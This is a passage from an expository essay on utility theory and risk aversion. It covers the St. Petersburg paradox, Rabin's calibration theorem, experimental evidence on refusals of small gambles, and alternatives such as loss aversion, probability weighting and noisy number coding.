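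But these agents make absurd choices because their utility levels off within a few dollars, not merely because it has a ceiling. The agent with γ = 1.1 and $50,000 prefers a sure gain to a coin flip for any prize, however large, only if the sure gain is at least about $51 million. For it to prefer the sure gain to a 99% chance of any prize, the gain would have to multiply its wealth by at least 10²⁰.

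Implausible caution can also occur without a ceiling. Cox and Sadiraj cite a laboratory estimate of γ = 0.76 for a utility function defined over the money won in the experiment. That function is unbounded, yet it implies that people prefer a certain $4.30 to an even chance of $77. The dilemma is therefore worse for unbounded utility. Anyone with an unbounded function would accept some gamble like Menger's, but someone with a bounded function that approaches its ceiling slowly enough need not refuse any gamble that a sensible person would accept, at sums anyone will ever see.

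### A bank that cannot pay

Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1731 that the value of the game depends on how much the other player can pay. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) still lists a bounded number of tosses and bounded utility as the most favoured explanations of the paradox.

In many modern versions of the game, the prizes start at $2 instead of $1. If the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, each of the first 40 tosses contributes $1 to the average payoff and all the later tosses together contribute another $1, so the game is worth $41. With a bank of 2²⁵ dollars, about $34 million, it is worth $26. Doubling the bank's money adds only $1. (If the prizes start at $1, the same two banks make the game worth $21 and $13.50.) A risk-neutral person who believed that the bank had no more than $1.1 trillion would therefore refuse to pay $50,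 and the refusal would not be evidence about that person's utility.

A limit on the bank's funds also greatly weakens the objection from gambles designed against particular unbounded functions. For square-root utility, Cox and Sadiraj use prizes of $1, $4, $16, $64 and so on. If the prizes stop at $256, the game pays $23.50 on average, and a square-root agent with no other money values it at $9. If they stop at 2⁴⁰ dollars, the average payoff is about $1.6 million, but the same agent values the game at only $121. An economist who cares only about sums of money that could actually be paid can therefore keep an unbounded function with little difficulty. Aumann's argument is unaffected, because its prize need not be money.

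### What people pay

If doubts about the bank explained people's reluctance, people should offer something like $15 or $20 for the game that starts at $1. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that they offer far less. A week before the bidding, the researchers gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 so that the money would feel like their own. The students' median bid for a real play was $1.75. Another 220 people answered a hypothetical version, with a median bid of $1.50. About 31% offered exactly $1, and only about a quarter offered more than $2.

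Hayden and Platt also asked about hypothetical games with a maximum prize. With a maximum of $8 the game pays $2.50 on average, and with a maximum of $32,768 it pays $8.50. Bids stayed at $1.50 or $2 whatever the maximum. Doubts about whether the bank could pay can't explain this, because anyone can pay $8. A ceiling on utility can't explain it either, unless people don't care about getting more than $8. When they changed the starting prize, from one cent up to $4, the bids rose and fell in proportion. A ceiling at a fixed number of dollars should instead matter less when all the prizes are smaller.

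Hayden and Platt argue that people bid roughly the median payoff, between $1 and $2, and so ignore how large the rare prizes are. Bids per play rose when they offered 10, 100 or 1,000 plays, as the median payoff per play does. They overstate their case when they say that diminishing marginal utility necessarily predicts the opposite, because under CARA utility ten independent plays are worth exactly ten times as much as one. The capped games are better evidence for their view. However, most of the answers were hypothetical, and many came from newspaper readers who had volunteered for surveys.

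*On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) reports an experiment with real money and prizes that the experimenters could plainly afford. They offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine coin-tossing games. The first game allowed one toss, the second allowed up to two, and so on up to nine. If the first head came on toss n, the game paid 2ⁿ euros, and if no head came, it paid nothing. Each ticket cost 25 cents less than the game's average payoff. Each person decided whether to buy a ticket for each game, and the experimenters carried out one of those nine decisions, chosen at random.

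| Maximum tosses | Ticket price | Top prize | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 87% |
| 2 | €1.75 | €4 | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 80% |
| 4 | €3.75 | €16 | 63% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 53% |
| 6 | €5.75 | €64 | 43% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 27% |
| 8 | €7.75 | €256 | 20% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 17% |

A risk-neutral person would have bought every ticket, but 26 of the 30 participants refused at least one, and 47% of decisions were refusals. Ordinary concave utility of total wealth does not easily explain this, because an agent with logarithmic utility and more than about €2,000 would also have bought all nine tickets. The longest game loses money about 88% of the time, which may have influenced the participants more than the value of €512 did.

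In a later experiment, reported in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues replaced the prizes with losses. They offered 15 students a fee for playing, equal in euros to the maximum number of tosses, and charged players 2ⁿ euros if the first head came on toss n. Students again refused more often as the maximum rose. People who doubted that the experimenters would collect a large debt, or who ignored small probabilities, should have found the longer games more attractive. A ceiling on the value of gains has no obvious bearing on this game, where the rare outcomes are large losses.

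The same researchers then replaced money with minutes of waiting in a laboratory cabin, and 50 students showed a similar pattern of refusals. Of 36 people in a separate group, 27 chose risky waiting times even when the average wait was longer, so the researchers had expected people to accept the games. But 19 of those 27 were only mildly risk-seeking, accepting two extra minutes on average but not six and a half, and none of them played the St. Petersburg version. The longest game also carried a small chance of more than eight hours in the cabin, while the longest possible wait in the other test was one hour.

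## Rabin's calibration theorem and small gambles

The students in Magdeburg turned down coin-tossing games with top prizes of a few hundred euros. Experimenters can collect thousands of refusals like these, but they can't hand out $50 million. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that small refusals don't reveal the shape of the whole utility curve. His paper *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* proves that if concave utility is what makes people refuse modest gambles, it must also make them refuse enormous ones that hardly anyone would turn down.

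Take a coin flip that loses $100 on tails and gains $110 on heads. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, has a concave utility function over total wealth, and would refuse this flip at every level of wealth. This person must then refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip, no matter how large the possible gain.

### The proof

Let w be the person's wealth, which is at least $1,000, and let r be the utility of their last $100, so that r = u(w) − u(w − 100). Refusing the small flip means that the possible gain adds no more utility than the possible loss takes away:

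u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100) = r.

The next $110 is therefore worth at most r.

Now suppose the person is $110 richer. They still refuse the flip, so a second $110 is worth no more than the last $100 they now have. That $100 is the top part of the first $110. Utility is concave, so the top $100 of any $110 is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of the whole. The second $110 is therefore worth at most (10/11)r, the third at most (10/11)²r, and so on. All possible gains together are worth at most

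r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

For losses, let D(x) be the value of the last $100 to someone with wealth x. Refusing the flip at x means that D(x) is at least the value of the next $110. The next $110 is worth at least 1.1 times its top $100, whose value is D(x + 110), so D(x) ≥ 1.1·D(x + 110). D never rises with wealth, so D(x) ≥ 1.1·D(x + 200) as well. Each $100 lost is therefore worth at least 1.1 times as much as the $100 that lay $200 above it.

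The first $200 lost costs at least 2r, since the second $100 hurts at least as much as the first. The next $200 costs at least 2.2r, and each $200 after that at least 1.1 times the one before. Losing $1,000 costs at least

2r + 2.2r + 2.42r + 2.66r + 2.93r ≈ 12.2r.

Tails costs at least 12.2r and heads can never bring more than 11r, so the person refuses, whatever the prize.

In *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2006), Cox and Sadiraj give a version based on marginal utility instead. With every $210 of extra wealth, the value of one more dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. Their steps are coarser, so they prove the result for losses of $1,680 or more.

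### How low the ceiling would be

The bound of 11r holds for every possible gain X, so u(w + X) never exceeds u(w) + 11r. The assumed refusals therefore imply that utility is bounded above. They also make the bound absurdly low, because no gain, however large, can add more than eleven times the utility of the person's last $100.

The choice between a sure $1 million and an even chance of $50 million can be restated with a sure $1,000 in place of the $1 million. Someone who has accepted the $1,000 and considers swapping it for a coin flip is risking $1,000 for a gain. By Rabin's theorem, a person who always refuses the small flip would keep the $1,000 even if heads paid $50 million or $50 trillion.

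A CARA agent with α of about 0.00091 is almost exactly indifferent to the small flip at every level of wealth. Each additional $763 halves the gap between its utility and the upper bound, so a gain of about $7,600 leaves less than a thousandth of the original gap.

Almost anyone with $1,000 to spare would stake it on a coin flip for $50 million, so their utility cannot have a ceiling this low. A higher, more believable ceiling would not explain why people refuse small gambles. The γ = 2 agent with $50,000 took a sure $1 million over a coin flip for any prize, yet it would risk $100 on a coin flip for any gain above $100.40. The CARA agent with α = 0.000001 would do so for any gain above about $100.01. At these stakes, agents with high ceilings behave almost exactly like agents with no ceiling, so a refusal to risk $100 for $110 is not evidence of a real ceiling.

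Harrison and colleagues set out the puzzle as three premises that lead to an absurd result: the person is a risk-averse expected utility maximiser, their utility depends on total wealth, and they refuse the small gamble over a wide enough range of wealth. At least one premise must be false, and economists disagree about which.

### Refusals over a limited range of wealth

Nobody could check a person's choices at every level of wealth, but Rabin's argument needs only a limited range. Harrison and colleagues quote his example of someone who refuses the small flip at any wealth between $100 and $300,000. With $290,000, this person must also refuse a coin flip that loses $2,000 or gains $12 million. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* also gives a case in which the same person refuses a coin flip that loses $20,000 or gains $160 billion.

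Refusing the flip over a limited range of wealth does not imply that utility is bounded. Above $300,000, the curve could continue forever as a straight line, though the line would have to be very shallow. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2012), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, consider a person who refuses the flip at 115 levels of wealth between $125 and about $24,000. For this person, an extra dollar at the top of that range is worth less than 0.002% of what it is worth at the bottom.

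They also calculate how the implications grow as the range widens. In each row of the table, the person refuses the small flip at every whole-dollar amount from $100 up to the stated limit. Expected utility theory then implies that the person prefers a sure $3,000 to an even chance of $100 or the sum in the second column.

| Refuses the small flip up to | Prefers a sure $3,000 to an even chance of $100 or |
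|---|---|
| $6,000 | $6,690 |
| $8,000 | $9,913 |
| $10,000 | $15,298 |
| $30,000 | about $47 million |
| $50,000 | about $400 billion |

The first two rows describe ordinary caution, and the third is only somewhat stronger. The implied behavior becomes absurd somewhere between $10,000 and $30,000, so the argument depends on people refusing the small gamble over a range of perhaps $20,000 or more.

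Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who refuses the small flip over a range of $20,000 would not pay even four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, which is worth $100 on average. If the range is $30,000, a person at the top of it would refuse a gamble that almost certainly gains $1 million, because it carries a 1-in-1,700 chance of losing $30,000. If the range is $50,000, a person at the top of it would refuse a gamble with the same gain even if the chance of losing $50,000 were only about 1 in 15 million.

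### Does anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

An agent with CRRA utility refuses a 50–50 gamble to lose $100 or gain $110 only if its wealth is below a threshold. The threshold is $1,100 with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), $2,200 with γ = 2, and about $1,100 times γ in general. An agent that still refused at $300,000 would need a γ of more than 270, and one that refused at every level of wealth would need γ to rise without limit as it grew richer.

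Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) defend expected utility in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*. Refusing a gamble over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion, which they compare with the levels that empirical studies find. They conclude that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility theory. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, paradoxes arise only for levels of risk aversion outside the empirical range. Watt (2002), in *Defending Expected Utility Theory*, had used a similar thought experiment against Rabin.

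Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler answered Watt that dozens of laboratory experiments show people refusing far more favourable bets over smaller stakes. Harrison and colleagues object that those experiments compare different people, whereas the theorem needs one person who keeps refusing as their own wealth changes. (Paul Samuelson's 1963 result about repeated bets depends on the same kind of assumption.)

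Rabin and Thaler's reply still counts somewhat against a weaker claim. If someone with $50,000 refuses to risk $100 for $110 even once, and has CRRA utility over total wealth, their γ must be at least 45. Estimates of γ are usually in single figures. One refusal is therefore very hard to explain with the utility functions economists normally use, though it does not prove that the person would make absurd choices over large sums.

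Safra and Segal answer Palacios-Huerta and Serrano by pointing out that their own argument uses shorter ranges of wealth. They suggest it is easier to believe that someone with $300,000 stops worrying about $100 than that an extra $20,000 or $30,000 would make the difference. This makes the premise more plausible but doesn't show that it is true. A CRRA agent that refused the gamble at wealth levels of both $10,000 and $30,000 would still need a γ of about 27.

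### Experiments on the premise

Cox and colleagues tested whether the same person keeps refusing a small gamble as the amount they hold rises. In one experiment in Calcutta, 30 students made six choices between a sure amount and an even chance of ending up 20 rupees below it or 30 rupees above it. The sure amounts were 100, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 rupees. The experimenters paid each student for one choice, selected at random. The 50 rupees between the two outcomes equalled a day's pay for these students, or the price of 14 bus tickets.

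A second Calcutta experiment used a larger gamble. A third experiment, in Magdeburg, used amounts as high as 110,000 euros, which the researchers could offer only by making payment depend on a casino gamble. The table gives the estimated share of people who preferred the sure amount, or were indifferent, in all six choices.

| Experiment | People | Range of sure amounts | Possible loss and gain | Estimated share |
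|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta | 40 | 50 to 5,000 rupees | 50 and 90 | 82% |
| Calcutta | 30 | 100 to 6,000 rupees | 20 and 30 | 43% |
| Magdeburg | 41 | 3,000 to 110,000 euros | 100 and 110 | 54% |

Under expected utility theory, people who follow the pattern in the first row throughout the range must prefer a sure 1,000 rupees to an even chance of 50 rupees or 32 billion rupees. By these estimates, this applies to about four in five participants.

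The samples were small, and the 90% confidence interval for the second experiment runs from 25% to 62%. Six choices also leave large gaps, so the argument depends on the assumption that people would refuse at the amounts in between. The estimates also depend on a statistical model that allows for mistakes but, in its simplest form, includes only people who always prefer the sure amount and people who never do. It treats anyone who really did start gambling at larger amounts as one of these two types making mistakes. Looser versions, which let people switch at the largest one or two amounts, gave similar shares.

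Harrison and colleagues looked for that change of mind and found it. Their students at Georgia State University usually chose the sure amount when it was $15 and usually gambled when it was $135, with the crossover at about $60. They conclude that the premise is false for this group but expect that other populations may differ. They also doubt the Magdeburg result, because a sum that depends on a casino gamble may seem hypothetical to the person choosing.

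The Georgia result defends expected utility theory against Rabin's theorem, but it raises another problem for the version that uses total wealth. The crossover is so sharp that it suggests the students were thinking only about the money in the experiment.

### Utility of income instead of wealth

Cox and Sadiraj reject the premise that utility is defined over total wealth. The axioms of expected utility theory do not specify what the prizes are, and economists who study auctions usually define utility over income, meaning the gain or loss from a particular decision. Under that definition, wealth does not enter the utility function, so refusing the small flip at every level of wealth is only a single fact about that function, and the steps of Rabin's proof do not follow.

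Their example is a function in which the utility of income y is 0.9y + 0.1 when y is below $1 and y^0.9 otherwise. However rich they are, someone with this utility function refuses to risk $100 on a coin flip for any gain below about $149. But they would risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412, or $20,000 for $53,470, which is cautious and quite sensible. The function has no upper limit, and they would give up a sure $1 million for an even chance of anything above about $2.2 million. So a person can refuse Rabin's flip at every level of wealth, maximise expected utility, and still have unbounded utility.

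Cox and Sadiraj also propose a model in which utility depends separately on initial wealth and income. It avoids the theorem's implications in the same way as a model based on income alone, but it also allows richer people to take more risks.

Defining utility over income does not avoid the problem if people are just as cautious when choosing between gains. Suppose someone prefers a sure gain of x dollars to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. Cox and Sadiraj prove that this person must prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any sum, however large. The person's utility of income must also be bounded. In *Loss aversion etc* (2005), Gelman describes a similar case, which he had used as a classroom demonstration in 1998. A person is indifferent between x + $10 for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of x + $20 and a 45% chance of x, whatever x is. The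 step from $1,000 to $2,000 must then add less utility than the step from $950 to $1,000. This person must also prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip between nothing and any sum, however large.

Loss aversion (the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains), Rabin's preferred explanation, has trouble explaining both cases because every outcome is a gain. Cox and Sadiraj wrote in 2006 that they did not know whether people behave this way. The later experiments in Calcutta and Magdeburg offered choices of this kind. If their estimates are right, expected utility theory fails to describe about half the participants or more, even when utility is defined over income.

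Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, questions a premise that the others take for granted, that the person believes the coin is fair. If the person's probabilities may differ from the stated ones, refusing the small flip commits them only to refusing bets on the same event that have at least as large a loss and no better a ratio of gain to loss. For a loss of $1,000, that rules out only gains up to $1,100. A person with linear utility who thinks the chance of heads is 47% will refuse to risk $100 for $110 at every level of wealth, but will risk $1,000 for $1,200. This explanation preserves expected utility over total wealth, but it requires people to doubt that an ordinary coin is fair.

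### Theories other than expected utility

Safra and Segal show that many alternatives to expected utility theory also fail to explain the small refusals while leaving the large choices sensible. They study theories in which people care about final wealth but do not simply average utilities. In the smooth versions, a person compares gambles close to any given gamble almost as if they were maximising the expected value of an ordinary utility function, though this local function can differ from one gamble to another. Safra and Segal prove that Rabin's chain of refusals still holds, provided that the local functions become more or less risk-averse in a regular way as wealth rises or as the gamble improves.

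In one example, a person refuses the small flip over a range of $40,000, even when they also face a fixed 0.2% chance of falling to the bottom of that range. At the top of the range, this person would refuse a gamble with a 99.8% chance of winning about $340 million and a 0.2% chance of losing $40,000.

The result does not cover theories with a kink, in which people stay cautious however small the stakes. In a simple version of the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, people count only half of any amount by which an outcome exceeds the gamble's certainty equivalent. They refuse to risk $100 to win less than $200, or $1 million to win less than $2 million. Their caution is the same at every scale and does not depend on a ceiling on utility.

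The economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory also escapes Rabin's theorem, because it treats every dollar as equally valuable and attributes all caution to how people weigh probabilities. Someone who gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.47 will refuse to risk $100 for $110 at any level of wealth, but will risk $1,000 for $1,130. Cox and colleagues found a corresponding problem for this theory. They offered people in Atlanta a choice between some chance of $14 and a lottery that cut that chance by ten percentage points but added a 20% chance of $4. They repeated the choice with the chance of $14 set at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. An estimated 74% of one group and 81% of another preferred the second lottery every time. Yaari's theory implies that people with this pattern prefer a sure $1,000 to an even chance of $98,000 or nothing. Across all experiments of this type, in three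 countries, the estimated share ranged from 56% to 81%.

Theories that transform both money and probabilities nonlinearly can have both calibration problems. Cox and colleagues find that a theory avoids them if it weights outcomes by their stated probabilities and measures gains and losses from a reference point that changes with the choice on offer. They note that a version of Harry Markowitz's 1952 model would meet these conditions, though nobody had yet shown that it passes other tests.

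*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) explains why it is so hard to find a theory that accounts for aversion to small gambles. Three requirements are in tension: that people are averse to small gambles, that they prefer a gamble which gives them a better chance of reaching every level of wealth, and that they take account of the risks they already face. Someone with a job, a house and a pension already faces uncertainty over many thousands of dollars, so a gamble of $100 either way hardly changes their total risk. People who refuse such a gamble are probably considering it in isolation.

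### What remains for the case for a ceiling

The disputes over Rabin's premises do not affect the validity of his theorem, and none of the proposed answers makes the refusal of small gambles evidence for a plausible upper bound on utility. The theorem does not apply if people stop refusing such gambles as they become richer. If they keep refusing, the explanation must be something that does not depend on how their utility behaves at very large sums, such as how they weigh losses, treat probabilities or isolate one choice from the rest of their lives.

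Researchers also cannot estimate γ from small gambles and infer the ceiling from it. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that the usual methods can go wrong even when the stakes only triple. In their example, Anne has a γ of 0.8 and Bob a γ of 0.3. Both choose somewhat at random, but Anne's choices are less noisy. Offered a sure $14 or an even chance of $6 or $22, Anne takes the sure amount 64% of the time and Bob 63%. If all the sums are tripled, the standard model predicts 68% for Anne and 77% for Bob, so Anne now appears less risk-averse despite her higher γ. A researcher with data only on the larger gambles would still estimate that Bob is more risk-tolerant, even though he takes the sure amount more often. Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals occur under CRRA and CARA for a wide class of assumptions about the noise.

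Rabin's theorem does not count against a ceiling on utility that matters only at millions or billions of dollars. A person could refuse an even chance of $50 million because their utility levels off. But if the same person, with $50,000 in the bank, also refuses to risk $100 to win $110, that ceiling cannot explain the smaller refusal. Something else must be making them cautious, and it may also be influencing their choice about $50 million.

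## Other explanations of why people refuse gambles

Most of the usual explanations of caution over small gambles imply that a person would give up a sure $1 million for a 50% chance of $5 million, so they can't by themselves explain why someone would refuse the same chance of $50 million. A few can explain refusals however large the prize, even by someone whose utility is unbounded. To keep the mechanisms separate, the examples below assume that utility is linear in money unless noted.

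### Loss aversion

A loss-averse person values a gain of x dollars at x and a loss of x dollars at −λx, where λ is often taken to be about 2. They measure gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have or expect to have. With λ = 2, a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110 is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45, so the person refuses it, however rich they are.

It is less obvious that loss aversion has anything to do with the choice between a sure $1 million and a coin flip for X. If people measure from their present wealth, neither option contains a loss, and they take the flip once X passes $2 million. But they may already think of the sure million as theirs. Tails is then a loss of $1 million and heads is a gain of X minus $1 million. In general, someone who treats the sure amount s as the reference point accepts when

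p(X − s) > λ(1 − p)s, or X > s·[1 + λ(1 − p)/p].

With a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2 and even odds, a person accepts the gamble if the prize exceeds $3 million. They would refuse a $50 million prize only if λ were at least 49, and they would then also refuse to risk $1 on a coin flip to win $48. At a one-in-a-million chance of winning, λ = 2 requires a prize of about $2 trillion. That is still finite, so loss aversion never leads a person to refuse every prize.

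### Narrow bracketing

People bracket narrowly when they judge each gamble alone and ignore their wealth, the other risks they face and the gambles still to come. This preserves caution that would otherwise disappear, but it doesn't make anyone cautious by itself, since a person with linear utility is risk-neutral however they divide up their choices.

Suppose a loss-averse person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and is offered a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $150. One flip is worth 75 − 100 = −25 to them, so they refuse it. Three flips together are worth +18.75, because gains and losses partly cancel before the person weighs the total, and the chance of losing all three is only one in eight. The same person would therefore accept the three flips as a package but refuse each one if they considered them one at a time.

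Bracketing can also make utility look as if it has an upper limit. If a person applies logarithmic utility only to the money on offer, ignoring what they already own, they will refuse any gamble that might pay nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. They would prefer a sure dollar to a 99% chance of $1 trillion, even though their utility function has no upper limit. If a coin flip pays $10,000 on tails, the same person prefers it to a sure $1 million once heads pays more than $100 million.

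A narrow bracketer might also have a ceiling on the utility of each gain. But that ceiling would apply to each choice separately, so it would not limit how much the person could value a long series of gains.

### Probability weighting

In rank-dependent utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin developed, people transform probabilities as well as money. The theory ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. If Pₖ is the chance of getting outcome xₖ or something better, the gamble's value is

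Σ u(xₖ)·[f(Pₖ) − f(Pₖ₊₁)],

where f is a weighting function that rises from 0 to 1, and f(Pₖ₊₁) is zero for the best outcome. For a chance p of X and otherwise nothing, with u(0) = 0, this reduces to f(p)·u(X).

Suppose a person's utility is linear in money and they give a one-half chance a weight of 0.4. An even chance of $2 million is then worth $800,000 to them, so they keep a sure $1 million. They would take the gamble if the prize were more than $2.5 million. To refuse an even chance of $50 million, they would have to give the one-half chance a weight below 0.02.

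The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of the same form as an account of rational choice. She holds that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to the better outcomes of a gamble, even if they agree about its probabilities and the value of its prizes. If f(p) = p², an even chance gets a weight of 0.25, and the agent gives up $1 million only for a prize above $4 million. At a one-in-a-million chance, the prize would have to exceed $1 million trillion, a thousand times Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world. So this agent refuses all such long shots with prizes that anyone could pay, although its utility is linear. If f gives no weight to small enough probabilities, as Nicolas Bernoulli in effect proposed, the agent refuses such long shots whatever the prize, as an agent with a ceiling on its utility might.

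Most estimated weighting functions instead give long shots more weight than their actual probability. In prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman combine loss aversion, curved values for gains and losses, and a weighting function that shrinks middling probabilities but inflates small ones. With their 1992 estimates, the value of a gain x is x^0.88 and an even chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.42. Someone who measures gains from present wealth would then give up a sure $1 million for an even chance of anything above about $2.7 million. If they treat the million as already theirs, the prize must exceed about $3.75 million. A one-in-a-million chance is weighted as if it were roughly one in 4,600, so someone who measures from present wealth would swap the sure million for a one-in-a-million chance of about $14 billion, whereas a risk-neutral person would require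 $1 trillion.

Overweighting small chances makes the St. Petersburg problem worse. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, show that a gamble with a finite average payoff can have infinite value under prospect theory, which cannot happen under expected utility theory with concave utility. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the original game also has infinite value. Each further toss doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by 2^0.88, or 1.84. It also halves the chance, but for small chances the weight falls only by a factor of 2^0.61, or 1.53. Later tosses therefore contribute more and more, and the total is infinite. *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* shows that avoiding this requires the power in the utility function to be lower than the power in the weighting function, and Tversky and Kahneman's estimates don't meet that condition.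 A ceiling on the value of money would solve the problem, so anyone who thinks people overweight small chances has more reason to want one.

### The dual calibration results

Rabin's theorem is a problem for theories that attribute refusals of small gambles to curvature in the utility of money. Cox and colleagues prove a counterpart for theories that weight probabilities nonlinearly, and illustrate the two results with two imaginary people.

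John Doe refuses Rabin's small coin flip at every level of wealth. This has absurd implications under expected utility theory, but not if he has linear utility and weights probabilities.

Jane Doe turns down an even chance of $30. She prefers a gamble with a 45% chance of $30 and a 10% chance of $10. Under expected utility theory her choice shows that $30 is worth at most twice as much to her as $10, and it commits her to the same choice if the 50% and 45% become, say, 80% and 75%. Nothing strange follows. Now suppose that Jane has linear utility and weights probabilities, and that she makes this choice for every starting chance from 5% to 95%, in steps of five percentage points. Write fᵢ for the weight of a chance of i/20. Her preference means

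30fᵢ ≤ 30fᵢ₋₁ + 10(fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₋₁),

which rearranges to

fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ ≥ 2(fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁).

Each step of five percentage points must add at least twice as much weight as the step before. The weights of all twenty steps add up to 1, so the first ten add at most 1/(1 + 2¹⁰). Jane therefore gives an even chance a weight of at most 1/1,025, and she must prefer a sure $3,000 to an even chance of $3 million.

With larger gaps between the prizes, fewer choices are needed. Cox and colleagues ran a version in Calcutta with nine choices and prizes of 400 and 80 rupees, and estimate that 72% of 40 students had Jane's pattern. Under linear utility, each step must add four times as much weight as the one before, and these students must prefer a sure 1,000 rupees to an even chance of a million. The difficulty remains if the value of money is curved as well. Provided that 400 is worth at least three times as much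 as 80, the same pattern implies preferring a sure 10 to an even chance of 330. This holds whether the unit is a cent or a million dollars, so the absurdity doesn't depend on comparing small stakes with large ones.

A movable reference point does not block the argument in general either, because the argument changes the probabilities but not the prizes. Strong loss aversion can block it, though. In the Atlanta version, with prizes of $14 and $4, suppose people measure gains and losses from the $4 prize. The proof then requires a gain of $10 to outweigh a loss of $4, and it fails if losses count at least 2.5 times as much as gains.

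Theories that combine curved utility for money with probability weighting are also still open to Rabin's original argument. A weight of 0.42 on an even chance of winning is low enough to explain, without any curvature, why someone refuses to risk $100 to win $110, but too high to explain why they refuse to risk $100 to win $150. If concave utility has to explain the second refusal, someone with that weight who refuses the $150 bet throughout a range from $900 to $30,000 must prefer a sure $3,000 to an even chance of $900 or $4.6 million, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cox and colleagues.

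The evidence for Jane's pattern is weaker than the estimates suggest. When the researchers counted directly, without allowing for mistakes, only 13 of the 30 people in the earlier version's Magdeburg data made choices that led to an absurd implication. Expected utility theory does badly on the same data, because it predicts that each person picks the same kind of gamble in all nine choices, and 28 of the 30 did not. Mistakes may account for some of that, but the result is still a problem for inferring a person's utility directly from the gambles they refuse.

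### Imprecise mental coding of numbers

People may also refuse good gambles because they have only a rough sense of how large the prize is. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) starts from research on how people judge quantities at a glance. People's accuracy in judging which of two clouds has more dots depends on the ratio of the two numbers. When people estimate product prices, their errors are similarly proportional to the price, even though they originally saw the prices as numerals.

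In their model, the brain represents an amount X by a random signal, drawn from a normal distribution around ln X with standard deviation ν (nu). The person also has expectations about what sums are likely, with a spread of σ on the same logarithmic scale, and combines the two in the statistically best way. The resulting estimates are pulled towards the expected sums, so that a prize twice as large seems less than twice as large. The strength of the pull depends on

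β = σ²/(σ² + ν²),

which is 1 when the signal is perfectly precise and falls as it gets noisier. The person chooses whichever option has the higher estimated average payoff. They take a chance p of X over a sure amount C exactly half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

Since β is less than 1, this ratio exceeds the fair ratio of 1/p. The person looks risk-averse although they are only trying to maximise expected wealth.

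Khaw and colleagues fit the model to one subject in a 1951 experiment, who could pay five cents for an even chance of a prize. This person was indifferent when the prize was about 10.7 cents, compared with 10 cents for a risk-neutral person. With the same parameters, the person would give up a sure $1 million for an even chance of a little over $2.1 million. To explain why someone would keep the $1 million rather than take an even chance of $50 million, β would have to be below about 0.18, meaning that the noise in the person's sense of a number is more than twice the spread of the sums they expect. The model was also built for small gambles, and Khaw and colleagues accept that ordinary diminishing utility matters for large ones.

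Their main prediction is that whether people gamble depends only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. They tested it on 20 Columbia students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. For each sure amount, they plotted how often students gambled at each ratio. The curves nearly coincided, although the one for $31.40 was somewhat out of line. This is good evidence for the prediction over a sixfold range of small sums, but little evidence that it holds for millions of dollars.

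In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked 28 people how much they would pay for various gambles. Bids rose more slowly than prizes, following a power curve, as they would if every tenfold increase in the prize raised the bid only sixfold. An economist could easily mistake this for concave utility. In their model, this pattern comes from noise in how people represent the prize, the probability and their own possible bids. The model predicts a weaker effect when people choose between two options than when they name a price. Bids that follow a power curve would also keep growing without limit as prizes grew.

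### Distrust of the offer

People may refuse a coin flip for $50 million because a stranger who offers one probably won't pay. In *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024) report ten studies with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. Overly generous offers led people to imagine hidden drawbacks, which made them less likely to accept high wages, cheap flights and free money. Wages slightly above normal did attract people, according to the University of Canterbury's *Sweet deals raise suspicions, Canterbury-led study shows*.

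Distrust can imitate a ceiling perfectly. Suppose that someone believes a promise of X dollars will be kept with probability K/(K + X), where K is $1.5 million. They hardly doubt a promise of $100, but give a promise of $50 million only a 3% chance. An even chance of X is then worth

0.5 × KX/(K + X),

which never exceeds $750,000. This person refuses to give up a sure $1 million for any prize, and their choices match those of someone who trusts the offer completely and has the bounded utility function KX/(K + X). The limit on the bank's funds in the St. Petersburg game works in much the same way.

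The imitation works only if the person trusts the sure million. If they apply the same doubt to it, it is worth only $600,000 to them, and they take the flip once its prize exceeds $6 million. People may well trust the sure amount more, because it is smaller and they can imagine collecting it on the spot.

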